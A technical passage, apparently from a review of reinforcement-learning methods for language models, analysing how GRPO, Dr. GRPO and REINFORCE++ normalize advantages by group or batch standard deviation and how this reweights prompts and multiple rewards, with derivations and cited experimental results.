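If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy apart from the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. A prompt with success rate $p$ produces one with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 0.8 percent at $p = 0.5$ and 66 percent at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8, 44 percent of prompts would produce a silent group. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples replacements.

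Dividing by the standard deviation cannot make GRPO's advantages arbitrarily large, because none of $G$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from their mean. The advantages never exceed 2.65 with 8 answers or 3.87 with 16, whatever the rewards are. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *REINFORCE++* when they warn that the advantage explodes as the answers' rewards become similar and the standard deviation approaches zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation $\sigma$ cannot get close to zero without being exactly zero. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, $\sigma$ lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies each advantage by a factor between 2 and 3. The learning rate could absorb much of this factor, but the most lopsided groups would still be scaled up about 1.5 times as much as evenly split ones.

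### The objective behind the division

A factor that differs between prompts changes how much each prompt counts, and for right-or-wrong rewards the resulting objective has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer $i$, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be its averages over the right and the wrong answers. Each of the $k$ right answers has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, so together they contribute

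$$\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar s_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\bar s_+ = \sigma\,\bar s_+$$

The wrong answers contribute $-\sigma\,\bar s_-$ by the same calculation. Bay and Yearick prove that the whole update for the prompt, before any ratio clipping, is $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Without dividing by $\sigma$, it is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. An evenly split group still moves the policy more than a lopsided one after the division, but the difference is smaller than without it.

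The difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ also depends on the success rate. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the expected gradient for a right answer. The gradients of all answers average to zero, so the expected gradient for a wrong answer is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. On average, then,

$$\bar s_+ - \bar s_- = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

In a large group, $\sigma^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Without the division, the two factors cancel and the update is $\nabla p$, so training climbs the success rate itself. With the division, the update is

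$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

and training climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, averaged over prompts. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long used the same function to give proportions with different means about the same sampling variance.

The function is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Raising a success rate from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10 to it, while going from 0 to 5 percent, or from 95 to 100, adds 0.45. When one network has to answer all the prompts, this can reverse the order of two policies:

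| Success on two prompts | Average success rate | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | **0.20** | 0.93 |
| 0% and 50% | **0.25** | 0.79 |
| 80% and 80% | **0.80** | 2.21 |
| 100% and 50% | **0.75** | 2.36 |

Of the two weak policies, the division favours the one that sometimes solves both prompts over the one that often solves only one. Among the strong policies, it favours solving one prompt every time at the expense of the other prompt. A policy that always solves every prompt maximizes both objectives, so the difference matters most when the network has to trade one prompt off against another or when training stops early.

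This result holds in the limit of large groups, but real groups are small. In the limit, one point of success rate has a weight of 4.6 on a prompt with a 5 percent success rate and 2 on one at 50 percent, a ratio of 2.3. A group of 8 usually misses the rare successes on hard prompts, and Bay and Yearick calculate that it realizes only 54 percent of the large-group gradient at 5 percent, compared with 93 percent at 50 percent. The weights are then about 2.5 and 1.9, a ratio of only 1.3. As $p$ approaches zero, the large-group weight grows without limit, but the weight for a group of 8 never exceeds $\sqrt 7$, or 2.65. Larger groups therefore bring the objective closer to the arcsine and strengthen the reweighting.

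The same attenuation appears in the Big-Math figures. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent contribute 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of 8, Bay and Yearick measured 14.3 percent without the division and 17.0 percent with it.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider only groups with both right and wrong answers, since other groups have no effect. Such a group of 8 has a success rate of at least 12.5 percent, even if the true rate is 5 percent. The baseline is therefore too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. They prove that right answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

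At a success rate of 5 percent, a right answer should get 0.95 before division but gets 0.83 on average. Nearly all of this gap arises because the answer's own reward is part of the mean. That multiplies the expected advantage by 7/8 on every prompt, which a higher learning rate would undo. The distortion is proportionally larger for right answers to easy prompts. At 95 percent, a right answer should get 0.05, but in mixed groups it gets 0.145 on average, because leaving out unanimous groups removes every case in which it would have got zero. If the trainer keeps those groups, the average falls to 7/8 of 0.05. The bias therefore matters mainly when code keeps drawing answers to the same prompt until they disagree. Yang and colleagues correct for it by giving hard prompts more weight and easy ones less, using a running estimate of difficulty, and report gains on five maths benchmarks.

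### When rewards come in degrees

With graded rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so dividing by it can enlarge tiny differences, just as whitening over a batch can. Four answers with rewards of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 get the same advantages as four with 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50. If a language model assigned the rewards, a gap of 0.01 may be just noise.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped the division for this reason in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained models on writing, instruction following and decision support, where no checker can determine whether an answer is right. Their reward averages up to three scores between 0 and 1: a judge model's verdicts on a list of criteria written for the prompt, the judge's overall score out of 10 divided by 10, and the share of explicit constraints, such as length limits,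 that the answer meets. With 16 answers per prompt, they set the advantage to $6\,(r_i - \mu)$. The factor of 6 is meant to keep the advantages about as large as they would be with division, and the two match exactly when a group's standard deviation is 1/6.

Suppose 15 of 16 answers get the same reward, and the judge gives the other one an overall score one point higher. If the prompt weights all three scores equally, that answer's reward is 0.033 higher. GRPO would give it an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only acceptable answer. With the fixed factor, its advantage is 0.19.

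Weng and colleagues say that a separate analysis validated their choice to omit the division. In their main results, the trained models scored 4.7 to 8.7 points higher on average across five benchmarks than the untrained models, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of omitting the division.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on games and other multi-step tasks, and found that the agents often drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but took little account of the particular input. To find out why, they sorted prompts into six buckets by the variance of the rewards among answers to the same prompt, and measured two parts of the gradient in each bucket. The part from the KL and entropy terms was about equally large in every bucket. The part from the rewards grew with the variance, but was still substantial on prompts with almost no variance,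 where it carried little useful signal.

They also proved that, for rewards with the mean subtracted, the norm of the reward gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing the advantages by that standard deviation cancels it from the bound, so the gradient no longer has to shrink when the differences between answers become trivial. This follows from their inequality, but their analysis does not include the division, and they did not test it separately.

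Their remedy is to filter the prompts before each update, ranking them by reward variance and keeping the top ones that together account for, say, 90 percent of the total. To check that variance matters, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Training on the highest-variance quarter gave a success rate of 21.1 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the lowest. Filtering can therefore protect against amplified noise without changing the formula for the advantages, but it fails if the variance itself comes from noise. The benefit disappeared when they made an environment's outcomes at least 80 percent random.

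### Runs with and without the division

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), published in March 2025, still subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, which the Dr. GRPO paper calls a difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by the answer's length, so comparing it with GRPO tests both changes at once.

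One such comparison went badly for Dr. GRPO. Wang and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with both methods, using 16 attempts per prompt, and recorded these peak success rates without their filter:

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| FrozenLake | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| MetaMathQA | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Countdown | 95.7% | 96.5% |

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid and gets a reward only if it reaches the goal. PPO and DAPO both scored 67 percent there, so Dr. GRPO is the outlier. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO in their main text. It may come from a change in the balance between the loss terms. With 16 attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, dropping the division by the standard deviation makes the advantages two to four times smaller, while the KL and entropy coefficients stay the same. The loss of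 the length adjustment or an unlucky run could also explain the gap, and the table does not show how much runs varied. On the other three tasks, GRPO and Dr. GRPO were nearly equal.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared subtracting only the mean reward with also dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 maths problems, with 128 prompts per batch and 8 answers to each, and tracked accuracy on six maths benchmarks. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly the same reward for every answer, so the standard deviation fell quickly. Dividing by it made training unstable, and subtracting only the mean worked better. On hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out and the two versions performed about equally.

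This test took the standard deviation over the whole batch, which makes a big difference when nearly all answers are right. A single wrong answer in a batch of 1,024 would get a normalized advantage of −32, while the lowest possible value in a group of 8 is −2.65. The result is good evidence that dividing by a small batch-wide standard deviation does harm, but weak evidence against GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation when rewards are right-or-wrong. That division is mild at $G = 8$, so it is unsurprising that *Magistral* found no significant difference between normalizing over a group, over a minibatch and not at all.

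Bay and Yearick's simulation shows a larger effect, in favour of dividing. It uses 6,000 prompts, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, and a policy with a separate parameter for each prompt. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start averaged a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. Because the prompts share no parameters, improving on one doesn't reduce success on another, so the simulation leaves out the trade-offs between prompts on which the two objectives differ. The division also makes every update at least twice as large, so some of the gap comes from larger steps unless the learning rate compensated for this.

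### What speaks for dividing

The simulation suggests that the division helps on hard prompts. If only one answer in eight is right, that answer is probably the most informative in the group, and the division gives it a larger advantage than it gives any right answer to an easier prompt. A trainer who wants the model to learn problems at the edge of its ability may therefore prefer the arcsine objective. But the function is symmetric, so prompts that the model already solves 95 percent of the time get the same extra weight as those it solves 5 percent of the time. On prompts the model nearly always solves, the rare failure gets the largest advantage in magnitude, and that failure may be a checker's mistake.

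Like advantage whitening, the division removes the reward's units, so rewards of 0 and 1, −1 and 1, or 0 and 10 all give the same GRPO advantages.

Across prompts, the benefit of dividing by each group's standard deviation depends on why rewards are more spread out for some prompts than for others. Suppose the reward is made from a list of criteria, as in the work of Weng and colleagues. If one prompt has 3 equally weighted criteria and another has 15, failing one criterion lowers the reward by 0.33 on the first prompt and 0.07 on the second. Without the division, the prompt with the shorter list gets much larger updates, although the length of the list may have nothing to do with the prompt's importance. The division puts the two prompts on a comparable scale.

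When a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, dividing its scores by their spread discards information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Doing so would be reasonable only if the scale of the scores were unreliable from prompt to prompt.

As with advantage whitening, one possible compromise is to set a minimum value for the divisor. For right-or-wrong rewards in groups of 8, a minimum of 0.1 would never take effect.

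### Normalizing over the whole batch

Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ normalizes rewards with statistics from the whole batch. The basic version works with a single answer per prompt. It subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does, and then whitens the result over the batch, typically 1,024 answers or more. A second version, for several answers per prompt, subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's answers and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

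Take a batch of three prompts with 8 answers each, of which 1, 4 and 7 are right. Without a KL penalty, the advantages of right and wrong answers are:

| Method | 1 of 8 right | 4 of 8 right | 7 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| REINFORCE++, whole batch | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++, group mean first | +2.21 / −0.32 | +1.26 / −1.26 | +0.32 / −2.21 |

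Whole-batch normalization ignores how difficult each prompt is. Every right answer gets the same advantage, and if all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, all eight get −1. The effect averages out in a plain policy gradient, but it adds noise. Subtracting the mean reward of each prompt's answers before normalizing removes this noise. Hu and colleagues recommend adding this step in harder settings, such as tasks with several rounds of tool use, where many attempts produce nothing useful.

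Both versions use the same divisor for every prompt within an update, so the update follows the gradient of the success rate $p$ rather than that of its arcsine. The version with the group mean is therefore Dr. GRPO's advantage with an automatic learning rate. That rate rises as the answers become more uniform, so whitening amplifies noise late in training, as it does in PPO.

Hu and colleagues also advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with whole-batch normalization, and say that the group-mean version works equally well with 0 and 1. Whitening turns both pairs of rewards into the same advantages, so the formula alone doesn't explain this advice. The KL penalty could be the reason, because moving from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap between right and wrong while the penalty stays the same. If so, halving $\beta$ would have the same effect.

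They compared REINFORCE++ with GRPO in several settings:

| Setting | Measure | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 8B model | Chat-Arena-Hard score | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Training on 30 AIME 2024 problems | Score on those problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| The same models on AIME 2025 | Solved with 1 attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| | Solved within 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Average score | 55.7 | 62.1 |
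| Maths with Python tools, 7B model | Average over benchmarks | 22.6 | 24.1 |

On the chat task, REINFORCE++ and GRPO tied in quality, but REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt to GRPO's four and drifted less from the reference model. On the 30 problems, GRPO learned the training set and nearly lost the ability to solve new ones. Hu and colleagues argue that comparing answers only within a prompt encourages the policy to overfit to it. GRPO may instead have learned faster, and a GRPO model stopped at a training score of 71 might have generalized just as well. The last row used the version with the group mean, which scored higher than both GRPO and PPO (21.9). That version also computed the KL penalty differently from GRPO, so the gain may not come from the normalization.

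Outside support for normalizing over the batch is modest. According to Hu and colleagues, ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 GPU-hours, found it "slightly superior" to normalizing within prompts. Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean in all their runs and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation had a clear advantage over dividing by the group's at both model sizes. Their study is not a fully independent check, because one of its researchers also worked on REINFORCE++.

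Liu and colleagues suggest that the batch's standard deviation is larger and so keeps the updates small, but this cannot hold throughout training. With right-or-wrong rewards, the batch's squared standard deviation is the average of the groups' squared standard deviations, and groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute zero. Once more than 56 percent of groups of 8 are like this, the batch's standard deviation is smaller than that of any mixed group, so dividing by it produces larger advantages than GRPO does. A more general explanation is that the batch version avoids reweighting prompts by difficulty, but the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of update size.

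### Several rewards at once

Trainers often want an answer to meet more than one goal, such as a correct result in a required format. The simplest method adds the rewards for these goals and normalizes the sum. This preserves the designer's weights within a prompt, since the whole sum has one divisor, but it can undo them between prompts, since each prompt has its own divisor.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a properly formatted one earns 0.1. For one prompt, half of the answers are right and all are well formatted. For another, all are right and half are well formatted. The table shows the advantage of the better half of the answers in each group:

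| Method | Half right, all formatted | All right, half formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then subtract the mean | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Add, then subtract the mean and divide | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normalize each reward, then weight and add | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation makes formatting as important on the second prompt as correctness is on the first, although the designer gave formatting a tenth of the weight of correctness. As the model learns to solve more prompts, more of the training signal comes from formatting. Normalizing each reward separately and then applying the weights prevents this. The formatting part of the advantage then has a standard deviation of 0.1 on any prompt where formatting varies.

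Separate normalization also helps when the rewards have different ranges. Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a judge scores style from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the two rewards are simply added, a right answer with average style scores lower than a wrong one whose style is one standard deviation above average. After separate normalization, the right answer scores higher, because correctness adds 2 and one standard deviation of style adds 1.

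The remedy has a side effect, however, because it changes the trade-off between the rewards within a prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, it makes training climb the weighted sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_j}$, where $p_j$ is the success rate on reward $j$. A requirement that the policy almost always meets therefore gets extra weight. Take 16 answers, of which 8 are right and 15 are well formatted, with equal weights on both rewards. Suppose the one badly formatted answer is right:

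| Answer | Plain sum | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, badly formatted | 1 | +1.00 | −3.87 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 1 | −1.00 | +0.26 | −0.74 |

The two answers have the same total under the designer's weighted sum of rewards, but the wrong answer scores much higher after each reward is normalized separately. Subtracting each group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep them tied. It would also preserve the designer's weights on every prompt, provided the rewards start out on sensible scales.

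Weng and colleagues took this last route, putting their three scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging them so that none would dominate because of its range. They steadily lowered the weight of the overall score from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. They explain that answers to the same prompt become similar in overall quality as training progresses, which makes the score less useful for telling which is better. Normalizing that score separately would instead have given the remaining differences more weight as its standard deviation within each group fell.
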